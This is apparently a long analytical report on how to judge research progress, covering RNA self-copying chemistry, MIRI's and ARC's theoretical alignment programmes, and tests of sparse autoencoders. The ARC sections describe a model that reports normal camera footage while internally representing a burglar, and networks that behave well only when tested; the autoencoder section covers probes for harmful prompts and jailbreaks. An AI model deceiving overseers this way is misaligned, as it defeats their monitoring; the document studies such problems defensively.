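In 2021 Szostak's group proposed a way round this, called the virtual circular genome. The cell would contain many overlapping fragments of one circular sequence, but no complete copy of it. Rejoining would help, because fragments would usually meet out of line, leaving a loose end to extend. Each fragment would need to grow by only a unit or two before the mixture warmed up and the fragments changed partners.

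Using computer simulations, Higgs and colleagues found that a fragment can pair in the wrong place if the same few letters occur twice in the circle. The fragment then continues with the wrong sequence, so the information gradually scrambles even when every unit pairs correctly. Circles of 12 to 20 units that encoded a simple hairpin could survive, but one of 44 units, encoding a hammerhead, barely survived with the most favourable settings. QT45, at 45 units, is just about at this limit. Every polymerase known before 2026 was far longer, so until then the result would have looked like a reason to give up on the idea.

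*Experimental Tests of the Virtual Circular Genome Model for Nonenzymatic RNA Replication*, a 2023 paper from Szostak's group, still called going from single copies to repeated cycles of copying "a significant challenge". Nobody has clearly managed it since.

### The 2017 retraction

In 2016 Szostak's group thought they had found a way to keep the strands apart. They reported in *Nature Chemistry* that short chains of amino acids, rich in arginine, slowed the rejoining enough for a template to be copied while its complement was present. Szostak later told Retraction Watch that he had been "incredibly excited" by what looked like a partial solution to a problem more than 50 years old (*Definitely embarrassing*, 2017).

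Tivoli Olsen, a member of the laboratory who had not worked on the paper, tried to repeat the result and could not. The test depended on adding enough of the complement to tie up every template, so that any copying would show that the amino acid chains had kept some templates free. Olsen went back through the original experiments and found that small errors in measuring and transferring the liquids had left some samples with too little complement. The spare templates in those samples had been free all along and were copied in the ordinary way.

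The group had noticed that the results varied, but blamed differences in how quickly they cooled the samples. Their fluorescence measurements of the rejoining also failed as evidence, because what looked like slow rejoining was probably an effect of droplets in the mixture merging and settling. The group retracted the paper in 2017. Szostak said they had been "totally blinded by our belief" in the findings.

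A simple control might have caught the error. The researchers could have mixed the two strands in one tube, divided the mixture, and added the amino acid chains to only one half. A shortage of complement would then have produced copying in both halves. Gianni and colleagues took this kind of precaution when they put a DNA tail on QT45.

The retraction is weak evidence about whether RNA can copy itself without enzymes. It removed one proposed solution and left the obstacle where it had been in 2015. But for about a year, anyone judging the field by how many of Szostak's eight obstacles had a published solution would have wrongly counted the hardest one as solved.

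### Which number to watch

From 2001 to 2013 the obvious measure of progress was the number of units a ribozyme could add, which rose from 14 to 95 to more than 200. A careful funder might have preferred to divide this number by the ribozyme's length, since the aim was for it to copy itself. The result would have been about 7% in 2001, about 50% in 2011 and over 100% in 2013. By that measure the programme had succeeded by 2013, but no ribozyme made a complete copy of itself until 13 years later.

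Both measures left out folding, because researchers could choose templates that hardly folded. A better measure would have been how much of its own sequence a ribozyme could copy in one piece. By that measure, the results in 2013 would have looked much less impressive, and it would have drawn attention to the problem that Attwater and colleagues took up a few years later.

In copying without enzymes, the record length even fell as the work improved. Orgel's group had copied 14 units of G and C. In 2020, *Template‐Directed Copying of RNA by Non‐enzymatic Ligation* gave the limit for mixed sequences as seven units in solution and five inside a model cell. Copying seven mixed units is more progress than copying 14 easy ones, since a ribozyme needs all four bases, but a graph of length alone would show a decline.

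Length was a sensible measure in 2001, when no ribozyme could add more than 14 units and nothing else mattered until one could. By 2013 folding had become the main obstacle, so a longer copy of an easy template was no longer much evidence of progress. QT45 can copy its whole sequence, so whether a ribozyme can do that is no longer a useful measure either. The next number to track is how many working copies each ribozyme makes before it breaks down, in a single vessel and without a helper made for its particular sequence, and that number has to exceed one.

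## Alignment: two attempts at a mathematical theory

Ribozyme researchers always had a number to track, such as yield or copied length, though it was sometimes the wrong one. Two groups that set out to find a mathematical theory of alignment had no comparable measure for years, because a half-finished theory has no such quantities. Both have published frank assessments of their own progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, turned from research to warning governments and the public. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a newer non-profit, narrowed its question until it could measure progress, and it published theorems in 2026.

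### Agent foundations

MIRI called its theoretical programme agent foundations. Its core assumption is that nobody can reliably align a very capable AI without first understanding, in mathematical terms, what it means to reason well and to pursue a goal. With that understanding, engineers could ask how far a real system departs from the ideal. The assumption could be wrong even if all the mathematics is right, because engineers might manage to align AI by testing and correcting it without the theory.

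The textbook ideal reasoner has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it reasons about. But an AI runs on a computer in the world, cannot finish every calculation, and may have to predict copies of itself or a more capable successor. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of good reasoning that allowed for these conditions, and their best-known success dealt with how to reason when calculations are unfinished.

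### Logical induction

If a digit of π is too far along for any computer to reach, a sensible estimate of the chance that it is a 7 is 10%. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that ordinary probability theory does not permit this answer. A coherent set of probabilities, one that obeys all the rules of logic, must give probability one to every provable statement, including the result of any calculation that eventually finishes. A coherent reasoner must therefore already know the digit.

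Later that year, *Logical Induction* (2016) proposed a standard that a limited reasoner could meet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the standard using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices and must buy or sell at them. A price of 50 cents means that it gives the statement a 50% chance of being true. Each day it thinks a little more and may change its prices, while a separate program slowly proves statements one by one.

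A reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast computer program can make unlimited profits by trading against it while risking only a limited amount of money.

For example, take an endless list of statements that various distant digits of π are 7. Suppose one in ten is true, and no fast program can find a pattern in which ones are. If the reasoner keeps pricing the shares at 20 cents, a trader can sell one share in each statement. The trader receives 20 cents per share and pays out a dollar on one share in ten, so it makes an average of 10 cents per share. After 1,000 statements it has made about $100, and the profit keeps growing. By definition, a logical inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must settle near 10 cents.

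The same argument applies to any lasting mistake that a fast program could exploit, so one criterion has many consequences. A logical inductor learns patterns in the truth of statements, often long before it could check the statements themselves. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion by simulating more and more traders and setting prices at which they cannot collectively profit.

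*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on this work, calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics. But the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a trader could make a million dollars from bad prices before the reasoner improved. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how long the beliefs take to become good. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it has to simulate so many traders.

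The larger gap is that logical induction describes how a reasoner should form beliefs, but not what it should want or how it should act on those beliefs. As with Miller's amino acids, success at one step was weak evidence about the others. That success also did not test the core assumption that building a safe AI requires solving such problems about ideal reasoning.

### MIRI's two reasons for stopping

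In 2017 MIRI began a second set of research directions, and its leaders came to put most of their hope there. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* reported less concrete progress than expected and said that MIRI was scaling the work back. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the new directions had "largely failed". *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* explains that he meant neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts there.

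This was not a verdict on agent foundations, since the same announcement lists two pieces of theory as the public research that interested MIRI most that year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, a way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which is meant for a reasoner whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right.

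In January 2024 MIRI gave a different reason for changing course. According to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, which MIRI expects if people lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves. In its April newsletter, MIRI added that it had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt work on the most advanced AI. By December, MIRI (2024) was in effect describing progress as far too slow and had made informing policymakers and the public its new focus, though it still supported some alignment research.

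The 2020 statement concerned the research approach, whereas the 2024 one was about how little time was left. More time will not help if the approach is wrong, but if it is sound and time is short, the programme is slow, and a treaty that delayed advanced AI by decades would make it worth funding again. MIRI's hope for a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward is consistent with a shortage of time being the problem.

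The argument about time also applies to the whole field, so it gives no particular reason to doubt agent foundations. It depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it will be, and a funder can reject that forecast without knowing any of the mathematics. Those who accept it should be wary of every programme that needs decades, however good its assumptions.

Neither statement reports a test of the core assumption, and outsiders have had trouble judging the 2017 directions. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee explained that MIRI had made its research private by default years earlier because it feared speeding up work on superintelligent AI. Years without a published result are weaker evidence of failure when outsiders can't see how much work was done or what it was on.

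People outside MIRI have continued parts of agent foundations. The 2024 paper on betting, for example, starts from logical induction and addresses how a market could price claims that nobody can ever confirm or refute. In 2025 and 2026, some of the new theorems closest to logical induction came from ARC, which also wants good estimates of quantities that take too much computation to calculate, but fast enough to use on real neural networks.

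### The tampered camera

ARC began in 2021 under Paul Christiano, with a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model that predicts footage from a bank's security camera. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal-looking footage even though its internal representation of the bank includes the burglar. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents internally.

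ARC worked on the problem on paper, using a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a network that would pass the training and still mislead people. Any possible network counts, even if it is unlikely.

Suppose the builder proposes asking the model questions that people can answer and rewarding correct answers. The breaker replies that a model could do well either by telling the truth or by predicting what a person watching the footage would believe. Both strategies give the same answers on every training question. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that the AI then has no reason to prefer one strategy over the other.

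The builder might add more sensors to make people harder to fool, but the breaker imagines a burglar who deceives those too. The builder might reward simpler models, hoping that honesty is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker then imagines a model that represents the bank so differently from us that translating its representation is more complex than imitating a person.

Playing this game is a quick way to get negative results. The chemists who tried to join ribose to a finished base spent years learning that the reaction works badly, while a breaker can sometimes refute a proposal in an afternoon. But like those chemists, the breaker rules out one plan at a time, and another may still work. The breaker may also reject a method because it fails on an imaginary network, even though it would work on every network that anyone trains. ARC accepted this risk because it wanted a method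 that did not depend on what future systems happened to be like.

The honest model and the imitator give the same answers for different reasons. To tell them apart, ARC needed a way to explain precisely why a network behaves as it does.

### Presuming independence

A full mathematical proof about the behaviour of a large network is probably too much to hope for. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a weaker alternative, a heuristic estimate that treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are related, and is then revised.

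Mathematicians have long done this informally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) mentions a 1971 argument of this kind for Fermat's last theorem, made more than twenty years before anyone proved the theorem.

For example, we can estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two, such as 11 and 13, without searching for them. There are 78,498 primes below one million, so a randomly chosen number in that range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If whether *n* is prime is independent of whether *n* + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is 0.0785 × 0.0785, or about 0.62%. That gives about 6,162 pairs.

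But the two numbers are related. Nearly all primes are odd, and if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2. Half of the numbers are odd, and each of those has a 15.7% chance of being prime, so the estimate becomes 500,000 × 0.157 × 0.157, or about 12,324.

Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect, lowering the estimate by a quarter. If it were independent for the two numbers, 4/9 of cases would have neither number divisible by 3. The actual share is 1/3, because this happens only when *n* leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. Larger primes need similar but smaller corrections.

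| Relationships taken into account | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| Division by 2 | 12,324 |
| Division by 2 and 3 | 9,243 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,665 |
| Division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,424 |
| Division by every prime | 8,136 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is within half a per cent.

The second row shows why it is hard to turn this into a general method. The argument about odd numbers is valid, but it made the estimate worse. Someone who wanted a high answer could offer that argument and stop. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem was therefore whether any procedure could accept good arguments of this kind without also accepting misleading ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that the next argument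 will lower its estimate, the estimate should already be lower.

### Can a network's behaviour be a coincidence?

This approach works only if surprising behaviour has a reason that somebody could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, and ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

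The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. A circuit that scrambles 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the scrambling is effectively random, about one in 1,024 of those, or about 1,000 inputs, should produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit had no such inputs. ARC conjectures that every circuit with no such inputs has a short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must also reject every explanation offered for at least 99% of random circuits, so that it can't just accept everything it is given.

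*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) brought the question closer to AI by proposing a version for neural networks with random weights.

By early December 2026, nobody had announced a proof or refutation of ARC's conjecture about circuits, whether found by people or AI. A refutation would be especially hard to find because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. If P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve any puzzle whose solution they can quickly check, a program could test each circuit directly, without needing an explanation, and the conjecture would be true. A proof would be of limited help to ARC, because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it.

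### Matching random sampling

Sampling, the usual way to learn how a network behaves, means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. In 2025 ARC made sampling its benchmark. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that, given a short enough explanation of a network's structure, an estimate based on that structure can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

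The approach is attractive because sampling is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in a billion billion, and estimating it by sampling would take roughly a billion billion samples. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the chance of each separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

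ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means made without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and there is a simple argument that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate gives 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. This is less perverse than it looks, because sampling would give the wrong answer for a network that had learned to behave well whenever people were testing it.

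ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, since the explanation could state the answer. The current version closes it by requiring good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. In practice, people would need another version, in which a program must find the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training.

Researchers can only test the matching sampling principle in particular cases. Unlike the conjecture about circuits, neither a person nor an AI can yet prove or refute it, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

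### Theorems about untrained networks

The most advanced case so far is the multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network made of successive layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a network with random weights, as it would be before training.

They start from the known distribution of the inputs and estimate, one layer at a time, how the values in the next layer are distributed, without ever running an input through the network. They describe each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how much the values vary and how far they vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computing.

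Wu and colleagues' main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers. For a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width (the number of units in each layer). The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its speed advantage doubles when the width doubles. The proof requires the error to be small and the units to apply polynomial functions, though they expect to remove the polynomial restriction.

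They also tested the method on networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers it was about 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times better. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method was worse than sampling.

The new method did best on rare events. When there is only enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,700. The new method still kept its typical error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

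Other cases have gone less smoothly. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that mechanistic estimation roughly matched sampling on random logical formulas and a geometric problem, but remained behind on a problem about random matrices.

All these results are about random objects, and nobody uses an untrained network, so for now this is a toy domain. ARC answers that training starts from a random network, so researchers must understand that case first and can then follow the changes that training makes. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult part for later. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, their method did slightly worse than ordinary training. They suggest that it may be reliable only before training has changed the weights.

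### A prediction made in public

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to estimate the average outputs of random networks, with $100,000 in prizes. Contestants could use any method, including sampling. ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, and that its existing methods broke down in deeper networks.

The first full phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, found that refined forms of sampling beat methods that work through the layers. A simple layer-by-layer method had about 40 times the error of plain sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one team started with an analytic method and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

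The survey has a large gap because the leading teams published nothing. Their errors were roughly 100 times smaller than the best published ones, and one participant's analysis suggests that neither plain sampling nor the known layer-by-layer methods could have produced errors that small.

This result is only weak evidence against ARC. ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, and a contest cannot show that no better algorithm exists. ARC had also warned about depth, so sampling would probably have won this phase even if the matching sampling principle is true.

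The second phase was a fairer test. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio was 32/256, or 1/8, in the first phase. According to AIcrowd's announcement, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Their ratio is 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had beaten sampling. For the version that follows cumulants up to the third order, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower than in the first phase. If sampling still won easily under these conditions, ARC would find that harder to explain than the first-phase result.

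An early entry suggested that the two approaches might work best together. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that was 75% layer-by-layer calculation and 25% sampling. Entries closed on 17 October.

### ARC's odds and its missing pieces

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, and he gives this less than an even chance.

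He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. The two bets account for only part of the doubt. If there were a 40% chance of both coming true, for example, the remaining work would have about a one in four chance of succeeding in time. That work includes extending the methods to networks trained on real-world data.

In a post on ARC's website, Mike Winer, one of Wu's co-authors, writes that ARC still needs estimators for many more kinds of network, a way to notice structure as training adds it, a way to deal with real data, and a precise account of what the AI should be aligned to. He says the researchers have spent very little time on the last of these recently. They do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in noticing structure. He writes that good small examples would be a huge win, and that "continued failure will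 be a huge red flag".

Winer lists an optional fifth ingredient, a way to detect when a network does well for the wrong reasons. This is close to the problem of the tampered camera, which ARC set out to solve. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

A critic could compare this with Carnap, who began with how evidence supports theories and ended with coloured balls in an urn. ARC began with how to make an AI report what it knows, and now publishes theorems about the average output of untrained networks. But the narrower question has given ARC a benchmark for deciding whether its methods are good enough, which Carnap lacked. *Competing with sampling* admits that ARC had no particular one before 2025. Now anyone can compare ARC's methods with sampling, and the contest showed that ARC's side can lose.

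ARC's programme is also small. *Heuristic explanations*, a review of the field, estimates that one to ten people work on it full-time. Even ten people would do only about 50 researcher-years of work in five years, so the lack of a decisive result is weak evidence that the programme is failing.

### What would count as failure

MIRI's leaders judged their 2017 research directions by their own hopes, which outsiders could not check. ARC has said more about what would disappoint it, though some of its statements are still vague.

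| Claim | What would count against it | Can outsiders check? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 directions will lead to a solution | Its leaders lose hope | No, the research was mostly private | None given |
| The best estimates for random networks are mechanistic | Sampling keeps winning, especially on wide, shallow networks | Yes | None given |
| ARC can identify the structure that training adds | No fully understood example, even a small one | Yes, if ARC publishes its attempts | None given |
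| ARC can find explanations for trained networks | The technical work fails | Partly | Perhaps 6 to 12 months |

Christiano gives the last time limit. He calls ARC's present bet specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is more useful than an open-ended promise, but he does not say which result would convince him that the bet had failed. Winer's red flag could serve as that result. If ARC still has no small example of learned structure that it fully understands by late 2027, that will count against the bet under both Christiano's time limit and Winer's red flag.

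## Alignment: sparse autoencoders and reading a network's concepts

ARC wants a theory of explanation before it studies trained networks, while other researchers have gone straight to looking for the concepts inside them. Their field, interpretability, tries to explain what AI systems do, often by studying their internal activity. From 2023, researchers in the field put much of their effort into one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of the previous year on SAEs published disappointing results and turned to other work.

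### Splitting activity into features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An alignment researcher would like to use these numbers to learn, for example, whether the model is treating a request as dangerous. But a single number usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

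*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind SAEs. A large collection of text may involve a huge number of concepts, but any one passage involves only a few. An SAE therefore converts each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept.

The SAE is itself a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the activation *h* into features *f*, by taking weighted sums of the numbers in *h* and replacing negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU). The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

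f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and the rebuilt version. The second part penalises large features, and a higher λ pushes more features to zero.

For example, an SAE with three features might receive an activation of only two numbers, (3, 4). In the decoder, each unit of feature A adds (1, 0), each unit of B adds (0, 1), and each unit of C adds (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from 3 units of A and 4 of B, or from 5 units of C. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours C alone. The encoder would produce that answer if its weighted sums for A, B and C were −1, −2 and 5, because negative sums become zero.

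The penalty can also make the autoencoder misrepresent the network's concepts. Suppose the network represents "French" and "dog" separately. If French dogs came up often enough, training the autoencoder would still favour a single feature for them.

Real SAEs are far larger. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used one with about 131,000 features, of which an average of 114 were active at a time. Because that is too many features to inspect by hand, researchers ask another language model to compare texts that activate a feature with texts that don't, describe the difference, and test the description on new texts.

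### High expectations in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 researchers applied SAEs to small language models and found features with clear meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The following year Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, some related to deception, power-seeking and bias. Anthropic also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. If researchers could list every concept in a model, they could search the list for dangerous ones.

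Researchers measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilt activations from a given number of active features, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check the features against. Between October 2023 and December 2024 they published at least eight SAE designs, and newer ones generally scored better on this measure. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used the features to classify text, newer designs did only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance.

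*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. How well an SAE reconstructed its data was therefore a poor measure of progress. The length of an RNA copy was a similarly poor measure after folding became the main obstacle.

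Readable features are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes experiments in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well for interpretability, in several settings, as features from trained networks. This suggests that the scores partly reflect patterns the networks never learned.

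### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were going to transform interpretability, they should already help with some practical task. They chose a task where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, which was using a classifier to recognise prompts from users who want help to cause harm. The classifier also had to recognise new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training.

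For comparison, the team used a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with a handful of SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier that used only a few relevant concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

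The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The hardest test used 3,850 held-out prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

Each probe's score was how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

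The best single SAE feature could not fully separate even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also ran linear probes on the rebuilt activations to find out how much useful information the SAEs had lost.

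| SAE | Drop in score on familiar test prompts | Drop in score on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A probe using the original SAE would rank about one in 20 unfamiliar pairs wrongly, while the probe on the raw activations made almost no mistakes.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version, an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them.

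Smith and colleagues gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to be a "game-changer" soon, if ever, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. But they did not call SAEs useless, and said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the main problems.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

One task might have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including linear probes. They also made the tasks harder by supplying few examples, making one class rare, mislabelling some examples, or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

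To compare the methods fairly, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on fresh data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under the harder conditions either.

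One example of what went wrong is a feature that seemed to represent living rooms. It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Some early results had favoured SAEs. When an SAE probe could use every token in a text instead of only the last, it beat the baseline on about 20% of datasets, up from 2%. When the researchers gave the baseline a good way to use every token too, the figure fell to about 9%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, says promising results had misled the researchers more than once, until they looked for a stronger baseline.

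The two studies are not fully independent. Two of Kantamneni's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the DeepMind post. Both studies mainly used SAEs that DeepMind had trained on Gemma models, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected both. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

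Other researchers found similar weaknesses when they tried to control models with SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment in which prompting and further training both worked better than SAEs at making a model mention a chosen concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a simple direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. But the two methods were applied to different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

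### What the tests refuted

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have outperformed the linear probe. An SAE probe that uses a few features is more constrained than a linear probe, and an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can only lose information. The SAE probe could do better only if restricting it to a few concepts helped it generalise, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect that. Smith and colleagues admitted afterwards that they were much less sure what a perfect SAE should have achieved.

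Losing to the linear probe is weak evidence against SAEs, because a sound SAE might well have lost too. The other measurements were more informative. If SAEs split activations into a complete set of concepts, a probe on the rebuilt activations should do almost as well as one on the originals. It didn't on unfamiliar prompts, and Marks's argument cannot explain this, because it concerns an SAE with nothing missing. Likewise, a feature for the concept of a living room should not stop working in French. These results count against the claim that present SAEs give a complete and clean list of a model's concepts, but they don't rule out a better SAE or a useful partial list.

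Nanda replied to Marks that the harmful-intent test was only one reason for the change of direction. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering new things. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, researchers should have found good uses for them more easily. That argument is reasonable if the researchers had chosen suitable tasks, but Marks thought they often hadn't.

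Marks also thought interpretability in general deserved some of the blame. If a classifier that explains nothing can do the job, nobody needs an SAE or any other interpretability tool for it. He expects such tools to matter most when no data can separate good reasoning from bad. One of his examples is a model that might be giving either the answer it represents as correct or the answer a person would believe. ARC's tampered camera raises the same problem, and a linear probe can't solve it without labelled examples that distinguish the two cases.

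Marks and his colleagues had tried a simple case, removing the influence of gender from a classifier without any data labelled by gender. They identified the SAE features related to gender and switched them off. This worked, but they later learned that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, though he still thought the approach could solve problems that almost nothing else could.

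### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues offer a different defence. In the failed tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or control. They could collect examples of it and train a probe, or just mention it in a prompt. SAEs should be more useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

For example, researchers have used SAEs to find out what makes people click on news headlines. They picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Others applied SAEs to data on which chatbot answers people prefer and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

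An unreliable feature does less damage when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. They can test a hypothesis without the SAE by labelling the texts directly, whereas a faulty detector gives wrong answers.

Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were known, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. But it does predict that SAEs should do well against other methods when the task is to discover something unknown.

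### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A list of active concepts does not explain how a model got from a question to an answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features make the steps hard to follow, because each usually combines a very large number of the network's units. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a component's output from its input. This lets researchers follow how one feature influences the next.

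Anthropic used a version of this method in 2025 to study how Claude writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then altered the features, and the results supported this explanation. They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One feature tracked the final digit, another tracked the rough size of the numbers, and together they gave 95.

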